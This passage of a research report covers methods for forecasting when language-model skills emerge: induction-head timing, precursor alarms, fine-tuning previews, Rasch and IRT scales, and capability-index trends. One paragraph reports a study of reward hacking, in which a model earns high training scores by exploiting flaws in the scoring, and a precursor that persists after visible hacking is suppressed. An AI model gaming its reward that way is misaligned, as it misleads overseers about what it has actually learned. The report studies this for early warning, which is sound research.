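To test whether the heads caused this improvement, the researchers changed the attention layer so that each token carried information about the one before it. One-layer models could then learn to use earlier text this way, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. Removing induction heads from small trained models also removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads form at the same time as the ability improves.

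### A formula for the timing

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads form. One is the batch size B, the number of passages that the model processes before each update to its parameters. The other is the context size C, the number of tokens in each passage. The heads form after about

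U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, but because each update now covers twice as much text, the model needs 55% more tokens. Adding the number of parameters to the formula did not improve it.

The researchers fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Predicted and actual token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the fit, because both counts are a number of updates multiplied by the same B and C. When the researchers left out a fifth of the models at a time and predicted the number of updates for those, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

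Individual predictions can still be far off. For the Pythia models, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that five sets of Pythia checkpoints still had no induction heads at 1.07 billion tokens but had them by 2.1 billion. Aoyama and colleagues also thought that OLMo models had probably formed the heads by their first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. Howe found that an OLMo model was still poor at copying at 8 billion tokens and had passed the chosen threshold by 12 billion. Copying ability can develop later than the heads, which may explain part of that gap.

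Whether induction heads form at all depends on the training text. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappeared within a passage and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When one token in ten was a reappearance, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. A developer who changes the data could therefore prevent a skill that the formula predicts.

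### Why correlation is not enough

The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't show whether a particular run is early or late. To find out, a developer has to monitor the run and raise an alarm when some signal crosses a threshold. Rank correlation is a poor way to judge such an alarm. This invented example compares three alarm rules on four runs, the last of which never acquires the skill. The numbers are training steps.

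| Run | Skill appears | Early rule | Late rule | Oversensitive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,990 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 5,400 | 6,390 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 6,990 | 6,000 |
| 4 | never | no alarm | no alarm | 5,200 |

All three rules put the first three runs in the right order, so each has a rank correlation of 1. The late rule is useless as a warning because its lead time, the gap between the alarm and the skill, is only 10 steps. The oversensitive rule has a lead time of 1,000 steps but also sets off an alarm for a skill that never develops. A forecaster needs to know the rank correlation, the lead time and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the skill that still set off the alarm.

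Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the skill never appears. If the skill eventually appears in every run, even an alarm at a random early step counts as correct. Howe therefore trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their training text contained no repeated sequences or because they had only one layer.

### Thirty runs and two blind tests

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings except for the random seed. The models acquired the skill, copying a repeated random sequence, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm triggered when a previous-token head gave at least 10% of its attention to the previous token.

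The order of the alarms and the order of acquisition had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to acquisition. Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using whichever loss threshold worked best in hindsight. That alarm had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the skill had appeared. The models' early, gradual improvement at copying did not predict when they acquired the skill (a correlation of −0.03).

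This result qualifies the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that skills arrive at random times in different runs. If most of the randomness lies in when the first component forms, a skill's arrival time may become predictable during training, even though nobody could know it beforehand. The method also gives advance notice. The estimates that Liu and colleagues made from function vectors do not, because they need other tasks' scores from the same checkpoint.

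Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In all 15 of the other runs, the model acquired the skill within that interval. The forecast was more precise than the usual range alone, since the interval was 300 steps wide and the 30 acquisition points were spread over 1,750 steps.

Howe then ran two blind tests of the rule, publishing it before training any of the models. In the first, the models were wider and the text had less repetition, and the forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs. In the second, Howe replaced the language with another of the same kind, and the forecast was right in 9 of 10. Ten runs is a small sample, and a rule that is right only 74% of the time would still be right in all ten about once in 20 attempts.

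### A language built as a trap

The alarm also did not go off in any of the 15 original runs where the model could not learn to copy. Howe had expected the opposite, and worked out that the language was the reason. Apart from the repeated sequences, each token depended only on the one before it. A model therefore needed the current token to predict the next one, but had no use for the previous token unless it was learning to copy. So the previous-token head didn't form in runs where copying was impossible.

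Howe then designed a language in which the next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head improved ordinary predictions as well as copying. In each of ten runs that could not learn to copy, the head still formed and set off the alarm, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A rule that required both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did acquire the skill, it had a perfect rank correlation and a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the improvement in copying had also set off some premature alarms.

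English is more like the trap than the first language, because the next word usually depends on more than the last one. An alarm based only on previous-token heads would probably be unreliable in real models. The same difficulty could affect precursors of dangerous capabilities. Writing code that reads files and sends network requests is useful in attacks but also in ordinary programming, so the components for writing it could form in a model that never learns to attack anything.

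Howe reports no false alarms from the combined rule in the study's 33 blocked runs, but at the 95% confidence level the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. At that rate, a developer who monitored 100 skills, ten of which were going to appear, might get ten correct alarms and eight false ones.

### When the training settings change

The two blind tests used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the same batch size. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the skill became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A forecast that the skill would appear about 975 steps after the alarm would have failed in both cases.

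The ratio of the step at which the skill appeared to the step of the alarm was much more stable, at about 1.19 across 80 runs. Howe used it to set a new interval, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and the skill appeared within it in all five runs of a third blind test with another learning rate. The new interval is also much easier to hit because it is wide. After an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from 6,105 to 7,480, nearly as wide as the full range of outcomes in the original 30 runs. It is useful mainly when a developer has changed the settings and has no earlier runs to compare with.

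If the same ratio held in a much longer run, the alarm would go off on about day 50 for a skill that appears on day 60. Howe has no explanation for the ratio, and nobody has shown that it holds for other skills.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), also a single-author study, found a similar ratio of 1.24 in public Pythia models. Dong fitted the ratio to five models and then used it to estimate when induction heads formed in six others, with a median error of 5%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Pythia models share a batch size and context size, and those that Howe examined all formed the heads at about the same number of tokens. A forecaster could have done well by assuming that the next Pythia model would match the last. The ten-seed Pythia runs don't offer a better test, because they have no saved checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, when the heads form.

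Howe also tested alarms on 466 training runs of small networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones, a delay known as grokking. On image-recognition networks, an alarm that combined several signals went off a median of 10,400 steps before the networks learned such a rule, with few false alarms. When Howe altered the training method, the median lead fell to zero because the new method disrupted the signals the alarm had used to avoid false alarms. A simpler alarm still worked with the new method but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere. Frontier developers change their methods between models, so an alarm that worked well on one model could fail on the next without anyone noticing.

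### Forecasts from fine-tuning

An earlier method needs no knowledge of a model's internal workings. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that still scored at about chance on a task and fine-tuned copies of them on examples of the task. The fine-tuned copies began to beat chance at earlier checkpoints than the original model did, when pretraining loss was higher, and using more examples moved this point earlier still.

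They described the shift with the equation

E(D) = k (log D)^α + c

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and c are constants to be fitted. Suppose scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.10 with 4,096 examples, 2.04 with 1,024 and 1.98 with 256. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the required loss by 0.06. With only the four examples that might fit in an ordinary prompt, the model would need a loss of 1.80. A scaling law can then estimate how much compute it takes to get there.

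Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the actual loss. They also measured how much more compute went into the first model that succeeded at the task than into the best model used to make the forecast.

| Task | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
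| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These figures use the earliest successful forecast, which forecasters could identify only in hindsight. On GSM8K, a later forecast made with more data narrowly failed. Even a reliable fourfold lead would give only five to seven months of warning at the frontier if effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, as the estimates by Bengio and colleagues imply.

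Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, the APPS programming benchmark, on which all of Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored below 0.2%. They predicted that the series would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so the forecast remains untested. In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed a fourfold lead as the furthest ahead the method could forecast.

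It is unclear why fine-tuning works as a preview. It might speed up the formation of a new mechanism, or bring out one the model already has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing circuits, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a failed test before fine-tuning is weak evidence of how close a model is to a skill.

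The method has a practical drawback for dangerous capabilities, because a developer would need to collect hundreds of examples of the harmful task and train a model to perform it. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, for example to break into a network.

### Precursors of dangerous capabilities

No dangerous capability has a precursor as well understood as the previous-token head, and Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. The closest candidate may come from *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which uses circuit analysis to study how language models detect software vulnerabilities, one of the skills needed for hacking. To use such a circuit as an early warning, researchers would have to find a part that forms well before the skill and show that it doesn't form in models that never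 acquire the skill.

Researchers normally find a precursor by identifying the mechanism behind a skill in a finished model and then looking for parts of it in that model's earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this way. A developer could use the method to tell when its next model is about to gain an ability that its last one had. It would help much less with the first model to gain an ability, because there is no finished mechanism to study.

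A precursor that predicts a narrow skill can also fail to predict a broader one that builds on it. Dong tested whether Pythia models could learn to label items from a few examples in the prompt, a skill that usually appeared long after induction heads. Models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters learned it at around step 3,900, and the 160-million-parameter model at around step 12,400. The 70-million-parameter model never learned it, although Howe found induction heads in that model too. Using induction heads to forecast this skill would therefore have given a very long lead time for the 160-million-parameter model and a false alarm for the 70-million-parameter model.

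Testing an alarm for a dangerous capability would require blocked runs, in which the model is kept from acquiring that capability. A frontier developer is unlikely to train a second full-sized model for this purpose, but smaller blocked runs may already exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that lack knowledge about biological threats because developers filtered their training data. If a proposed precursor of that knowledge appeared in these models, it would be a false alarm, since the knowledge itself is missing.

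Researchers have made more progress on forecasting a propensity, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes an internal precursor that develops before a model openly hacks its reward. The precursor predicts the onset and severity of reward hacking better than the current rate of hacking does. It also persists when a more accurate reward suppresses the visible hacking, so a warning system based on it could still flag a model that has stopped hacking.

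## How psychometric models turn an order into a scale

Researchers can forecast a skill from a precursor only if they know the mechanism behind the skill, and they rarely do for dangerous capabilities. Building a scale requires only test results. Psychometricians, who study how to measure human abilities, have worked out the conditions those results must meet for researchers to turn an order of skills into distances between the skills.

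### Guttman's perfect scale

In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman described the strictest case. On a Guttman scale, a test-taker who passes a hard item (a single question or task) also passes every easier one. These invented results for four models form such a scale.

| Model | Plurals | Addition | Program repair | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
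| 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

On this scale, a model's total number of passes shows exactly which skills it has. For example, any model with two passes has plurals and addition. Four skills can produce 2^4 = 16 patterns of passes and failures, but only five fit the scale. If all models acquired skills in one fixed order and never lost any, their results would always fit.

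The results of these four models do not.

| Model | Plurals | Addition | Program repair | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 6 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 7 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 8 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Model 6 can repair programs but can't add, and the reverse is true of Model 7, so no order of the columns fits both models. Gemma's and phi-2's results conflicted in the same way on multiplying large numbers and comparing fractions.

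Real results always contain some exceptions, because models make slips and lucky guesses. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, gives an example with 50 language models and 100 questions. Sorting the models by total score and the questions by how many models got them right gathers the correct answers towards one corner of the table, but they thin out gradually, without the sharp edge of a Guttman scale.

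A perfect scale also gives only an order, with no distances.

### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch replaced certainty with probability. In the model that he published in 1960, the chance that a test-taker passes an item is

P = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes the item half the time, and a model two points stronger passes it 88% of the time.

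The formula puts the items in the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. A model's ability is the same number for every item, and σ always rises, so every model has a better chance of passing the easier of two items. On a graph of pass rate against ability, all the items have the same S-shaped curve, shifted left or right, and the curves never cross.

The exceptions that spoil a Guttman scale are what allow the Rasch model to measure distances. The odds of passing an item, P/(1 − P), equal e^(ability − difficulty). Now take only the models that passed exactly one of two items. The chance of passing addition and failing program repair, divided by the chance of the reverse, is

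e^(ability − difficulty of addition) / e^(ability − difficulty of repair) = e^(difficulty of repair − difficulty of addition)

The models' ability cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't matter whether they are weak or strong. If 60 models passed only addition and 20 passed only program repair, the ratio is 3, and program repair is harder by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If no model had passed only program repair, the estimated distance would be infinite.

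A one-point advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by e, about 2.7. A given difference in ability therefore means the same thing anywhere on the scale. The scale's zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius, so a model with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as a model with an ability of 1.

The choice of pass mark doesn't affect the order either. To pass an item with probability c, a model needs an ability of

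difficulty + ln(c/(1 − c))

The second term is 0 for a criterion of 50% and 1.39 for 80%, so raising the criterion from 50% to 80% moves every acquisition point up by 1.39 and doesn't change the order of the items.

### Discrimination and crossing curves

Learning curves for real skills differ in steepness. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a discrimination as well as a difficulty:

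P = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

A high discrimination means that the pass rate climbs steeply as ability rises. The ability needed for a pass rate of c is now

difficulty + ln(c/(1 − c)) / discrimination

so a stricter criterion delays items with low discrimination more than items with high discrimination.

Suppose item A has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1, and item B has a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0. If a model acquires an item when its chance of success reaches 50%, it acquires B at an ability of 0 and A at an ability of 1, so B comes first. If the criterion is 80%, it acquires A at 1 + 1.39/2 = 1.69 and B at 0 + 1.39/0.5 = 2.77, so A comes first.

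| Ability | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% |

The curves cross at an ability of 1.33, where both pass rates are 66%. Any criterion below 66% puts B first, and any criterion above it puts A first.

In this model, the curves of two items with different discriminations always cross, but the crossing may not matter in practice. For example, if one item had a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and another had a discrimination of 1.2 and a difficulty of 3, their curves would cross at an ability of 18, where a language model would pass both items almost every time. Crossings mostly affect the order of items with similar difficulties or very different discriminations.

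For a dangerous capability, the relevant criterion may be well below 50%, since an attacker can try more than once. At 10%, the term ln(c/(1 − c)) is −2.20. A model reaches this pass rate on A at an ability of −0.10, about one point below the ability at which it reaches 50%. On B, it reaches 10% at −4.39, more than four points below the ability at which it reaches 50%. If B were a hacking task, models would occasionally succeed at it long before testers recorded that any of them had acquired it.

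Guessing can also make curves cross, even when discriminations are equal. The three-parameter model adds a minimum pass rate for each item, such as 50% for a true-or-false question. Suppose a true-or-false question has a difficulty of 1 and an open question has a difficulty of 0, both with a discrimination of 1. At a 60% criterion, a model acquires the true-or-false question first, at an ability of −0.39, and the open question at 0.41. At a 90% criterion, it acquires the open question first, at 2.20, and the true-or-false question at 2.39. Equal discriminations therefore guarantee a fixed order only among items that are equally easy to guess.

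Crossing curves do less damage to a ranking of models. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item under the two-parameter model too. A leaderboard needs only this property. Someone who wants to predict a model's next skill needs the items, rather than the models, to stay in order. (Gemma and phi-2 break even the ranking of models, and describing them takes more than one ability.)

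### Testing whether the order is the same for every model

Psychometricians call this condition invariant item ordering. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) defines it to mean that if one item is harder than another for any test-taker, it must be harder for all of them. The Rasch model guarantees this. So does any model in which the curves plotting each item's chance of a correct answer against ability rise without crossing, whatever their shape, but such a model doesn't necessarily provide the distances between items that the Rasch model does.

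To test whether the order is the same for weak and strong test-takers, psychometricians usually take each pair of items, group people by their scores on the remaining items, and compare the two pass rates within each group. For items A and B above, a group with an ability of 0 would pass B more often than A (50% versus 12%), while a group with an ability of 2 would pass A more often than B (88% versus 73%). If a reversal is too large to be due to chance, the order is not invariant.

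Testers can check this more directly with language models than with people. A person remembers a question, so nobody can measure how often the same person would pass it on a first attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model which keeps no memory between attempts can answer the same question many times, so testers can estimate its pass rate on each item. With 100 attempts, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Testers could then see whether two items really change places from one model to another.

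Nobody seems to have published a formal test of invariant item ordering on language models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They ranked the questions in each of 25 benchmarks by how often models solved them, then counted the pairs in which an individual model did worse on the question ranked easier. The rate ranged from 6% on a set of programming-contest problems to 29% on a set of logic puzzles.

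These rates include both real reversals and reversals due to chance. On many of the benchmarks, each model made four attempts at each question. If a model's true pass rates on two questions are 60% and 50%, it will score lower on the easier one about 26% of the time by chance. The figures are compatible with a shared order, but a formal test is needed to estimate how many reversals remain after allowing for chance.

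Sun and colleagues also compared the Rasch model with the two-parameter model, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The Rasch model scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the two-parameter model fitted better but its estimates were unreliable. These results are weak evidence that discriminations are equal, because most of the benchmarks had data from only 12 language models. That is too few to estimate each question's discrimination precisely, so the Rasch model could score better even if discriminations differed.

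*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) plotted success against difficulty for 20 models on each of four benchmarks. Each model did well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, and stronger models' pass rates dropped at a higher difficulty. A shared order would produce this pattern. But the curves average success over questions of similar difficulty, which would hide cases where two such questions swap places in the order from one model to another.

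Scalability coefficients, a related family of statistics, measure how closely results on different items are related. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) uses new versions of them to find faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer key, in three AI benchmarks. The method checks whether models that do well on one item also tend to do well on another. Items A and B would pass this check even though their curves cross, because stronger models do better on both.

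The order can also change for the same models when the test changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates the difficulty of the same questions in several languages. Under the Rasch model, the rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.50 for a set of mathematics problems and 0.52 for MMLU. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the differences between languages. This suggests that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends partly on its wording.

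When items don't fit the Rasch model, some psychometricians remove them and others switch to a more flexible model. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but Stanford AIMS Lab warns that deleting enough items can make almost any data fit, even random noise. A forecaster also can't drop a dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws, just because its curve is too flat. Even if the items fit, the result applies only to those items and the language models tested, so it doesn't guarantee that a new model will show the same order.

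### Estimating abilities and difficulties

Researchers start with a table of passes and failures that has a row for each model and a column for each item. They don't know the models' abilities or the items' difficulties, so they look for the combination of values that makes the observed results most probable. The calculation for addition and program repair is a simple case, with two items and no need to know the abilities.

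Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so researchers have to choose a zero. They often use the average ability of the models in the sample as zero and the standard deviation of those abilities as the unit. In *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain that an ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above that average. The same model would get a different number in a stronger sample, which matters when comparing scales from different years.

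An item that every model fails has no measurable difficulty. A higher difficulty estimate always makes the observed failures more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns of this problem for items that are too hard or too easy, and adds that small samples of models increase the risk. Researchers can prevent it by assuming that difficulties follow a bell curve, as Sun and colleagues did. The estimate is then finite, but it depends heavily on that assumption for an item that no model has passed, such as a test of a dangerous capability that no model yet has.

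The number of models limits how precisely we can estimate the difficulty of the other items. If n models each attempt an item once, and their abilities are all known and close to the item's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is about 2/√n. That is 0.58 points for 12 models and 0.2 for 100. If all 12 models were three points away from the item's difficulty, the error would be about 1.4.

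Recent studies have used four main estimation tools:

- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve, and finds the item values that fit best when averaged over it.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of abilities and difficulties, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimates are.
- Variational inference replaces this sampling with a faster approximation.
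- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, developed for language models, uses a pair of neural networks to estimate abilities and item values together.

Faster estimation methods usually give less information about how uncertain their results are. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) describes the most accurate sampling methods as prohibitively slow, and marginal maximum likelihood as faster but poor at capturing uncertainty. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, notes that the neural estimator and the methods compared with it gave single best estimates without margins of error, and proposes a way to add them. Without those margins, a list of difficulties always looks like a definite order, even if half of the neighbouring items could be reversed.

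### When few or clustered models make a scale unreliable

Researchers designed most of these methods for school and university exams, where many people answer a modest number of questions. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the methods work in that setting, using simulated results for which the true abilities and difficulties are known. The simulations are based on six widely used benchmarks and cover the four tools under 18,000 conditions, with three versions of item response theory.

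The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Errors in the item estimates matter more for forecasting, because the order of skills comes from them.

Language models often cluster in ability, since many belong to the same few families and sizes. This can make it hard to tell which of two items is harder. Suppose ten models have an ability of −3 and ten have an ability of 3, and two items have difficulties of −1 and 1. On average, 11 of the 20 models will pass the easier item and 9 will pass the harder one, a difference that luck could easily reverse. If all 20 models had an ability of 0, about 15 would pass the easier item and 5 the harder one. The clustered sample covers a wider range of abilities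 but has no models in the range where pass rates on the two items differ most.

A large sample of models can contain less variety than its size suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they cover only 50 combinations of family and size. When the researchers split the models into two random halves and estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 questions in each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. The estimates are therefore precise for this population. But each half is likely to contain close relatives of the models in the other, so the result doesn't show that the same questions would be hard for a new family. Splitting the sample by family would test that better.

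Sun and colleagues tested how much the order of questions depended on any one of their 12 models by leaving out one model at a time. On every benchmark they tested this way, the new orders had an average rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the original, so no single model determined the order. But any two of these samples share at least ten models, and the order from a new set of 12 could differ much more.

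### From finished models to a single training run

Most of these scales compare finished models with one another, while a forecast during training concerns one model as it changes. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static measurement, which treats ability as fixed, from dynamic measurement, which follows it over time. Item response theory in its usual form is static. It can estimate an ability for each checkpoint, but it doesn't require a model to acquire skills during training in the order of difficulty found among finished models.

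Post-training could easily make the order of difficulty across finished models differ from the order in which a single model learns skills. Suppose every developer teaches its models to answer in a fixed format at the end of training. Nearly all finished models would then pass a test of the format, so its difficulty on the scale would be low, perhaps −2, with addition at 0. But during pretraining, a model might learn to add long before it can keep to the format. The scale would then predict the wrong order for the training run, even though it describes finished models correctly.

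The Rasch model also assumes that progress is even across items, so when a language model's ability rises by one point, its odds of success rise 2.7-fold on every item, easy or hard. Sun and colleagues argue that gains in training are often local, so that a model improves a lot on questions in one range of difficulty and little elsewhere. They prove that a benchmark with no questions in that range can miss the improvement entirely, however many times testers repeat it. A forecaster using that benchmark would then see no change in estimated ability even though the model had gained skills.

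A scale for training runs should therefore include checkpoints among its test-takers. Liu and colleagues tested around 180 checkpoints on 91 tasks. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so they would provide far less information than 180 independent models, but researchers could still use them to estimate task difficulties and compare these with estimates from finished models.

A simple test for crossing curves would be to use the same data to compare each model's order at 50% accuracy with its own order at 80%, among the tasks it acquires under both criteria. This would show how much the choice of criterion matters. The correlations that Liu and colleagues report don't show this, because they compare different models under one criterion at a time, and all the models could reverse the same pairs of tasks between 50% and 80%.

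## Forecasting from an ability scale

Once models and questions share a scale, a forecaster can predict a future model's ability, usually from its training compute or release date. Each question's curve then gives the probability that a model of that ability will answer it correctly, and the average of these probabilities is the model's expected score on the benchmark.

In this invented example, a model trained with 10^22 arithmetic operations has an ability of 0, and each tenfold increase in compute adds one point. The benchmark has three questions, with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, and each question has a discrimination of 1.

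| Training compute | Ability | Easy question | Middle question | Hard question | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 21% |
| 10^24 | 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 10^26 | 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 79% |

A forecaster who has models only up to 10^24 operations must assume that the straight line continues for another factor of 100. If ability at 10^26 turned out to be 3 or 5 instead of 4, the chance of passing the hard question would be 27% or 73% instead of 50%. The forecaster also needs to know that the hard question has a difficulty of 4, and can learn this only from the smaller models' rare successes.

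### Forecasting from compute

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, using 6,612 model checkpoints. The models came in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and had trained on 25 mixtures of data. The 37,682 questions came from ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

Ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute on all ten benchmarks. The researchers fitted this line to the final checkpoint of each model size, because the learning rate changes during training, which makes earlier checkpoints hard to compare by compute. The line can therefore predict a larger model's ability at the end of training, but not when a skill will appear during training.

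They used the probability that a model gave to the correct option instead of marking its answer right or wrong. In simulations, this recovered the questions' difficulties almost perfectly from only two models, while right-or-wrong marking needed at least 64 models. This was a best case, because they generated the simulated probabilities with very little noise from the same formula they then fitted.

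They estimated the questions' difficulty and discrimination from models trained on five of the mixtures, and kept the other 20 mixtures for testing. To measure a new model's ability on a benchmark, they asked it 50 questions, choosing each one to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. Across all ten benchmarks, that is 500 questions, or about 1.3% of the total.

Truong and colleagues tested forecasts for larger models by using smaller ones to predict, for every pair of test mixtures, which would do better at 1 billion parameters. Their method matched the best conventional scaling law on three benchmarks, including MMLU, and beat the alternatives on four others. On the remaining three, it showed no useful trend.

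A plausible explanation for the three failures is that the questions were too similar in difficulty to measure a model's ability well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 points, compared with 0.55 on a set of harder science questions.

This test measures only whether the method ranks training mixtures correctly. The method could rank every pair correctly and still predict every score 10 points too low. That error wouldn't affect a developer's choice of data, but it could throw off a prediction of when a skill will appear.

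In a separate test, the researchers estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used that estimate to predict its results on the harder half. They also used ability estimates from an easy set of science questions to predict results on a harder set. The predictions closely matched the actual results, even though the researchers hadn't used the new models' answers to the harder questions.

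However, models from the five calibration mixtures had already answered those harder questions, so their difficulties were known. The test therefore shows that the method can predict how a new model will do on questions that similar models have already tried. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to established benchmarks.

### Forecasting from release dates

For many benchmarks, only total scores are available. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each benchmark as if it were a single question:

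score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model with C = D scores 50%. The slope α corresponds to discrimination and is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. The researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1 to fix the scale's zero and unit.

The dataset contains 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. The scale can therefore cover years in which new benchmarks replaced old ones that had become too easy.

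The equation contains no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Leaving out random sets of benchmarks hardly changed this rate. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, so the estimate depends more on the starting date than on the choice of benchmarks.

The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it rescales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. We can convert between the two scales using models that appear on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 in the paper. GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65, and scored 149.63 in an early version of the index. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 23.4 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 12.9 points a year, with an interval from 10.5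 to 15.7.

The table extends the 2025 trend from GPT-5, released in August 2025, and compares the projected scores with those Epoch AI published for later models that were the best when released.

| Model | Release | ECI predicted by 2025 trend | Range from uncertainty in the slope | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.6 | 153.0–154.4 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.4 | 156.1–159.0 | 158.6 |
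| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.1 | 157.5–161.1 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 160.8 | 158.8–163.1 | 162.5 |

The trend's forecasts for the last three models were too low by at most about two months of progress. The published scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so these are good forecasts.

The forecasts also held up in the autumn. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The 2025 trend had reached 164 by mid-September. Epoch AI also fitted a newer line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That line rises by 14 points a year and had reached 166.

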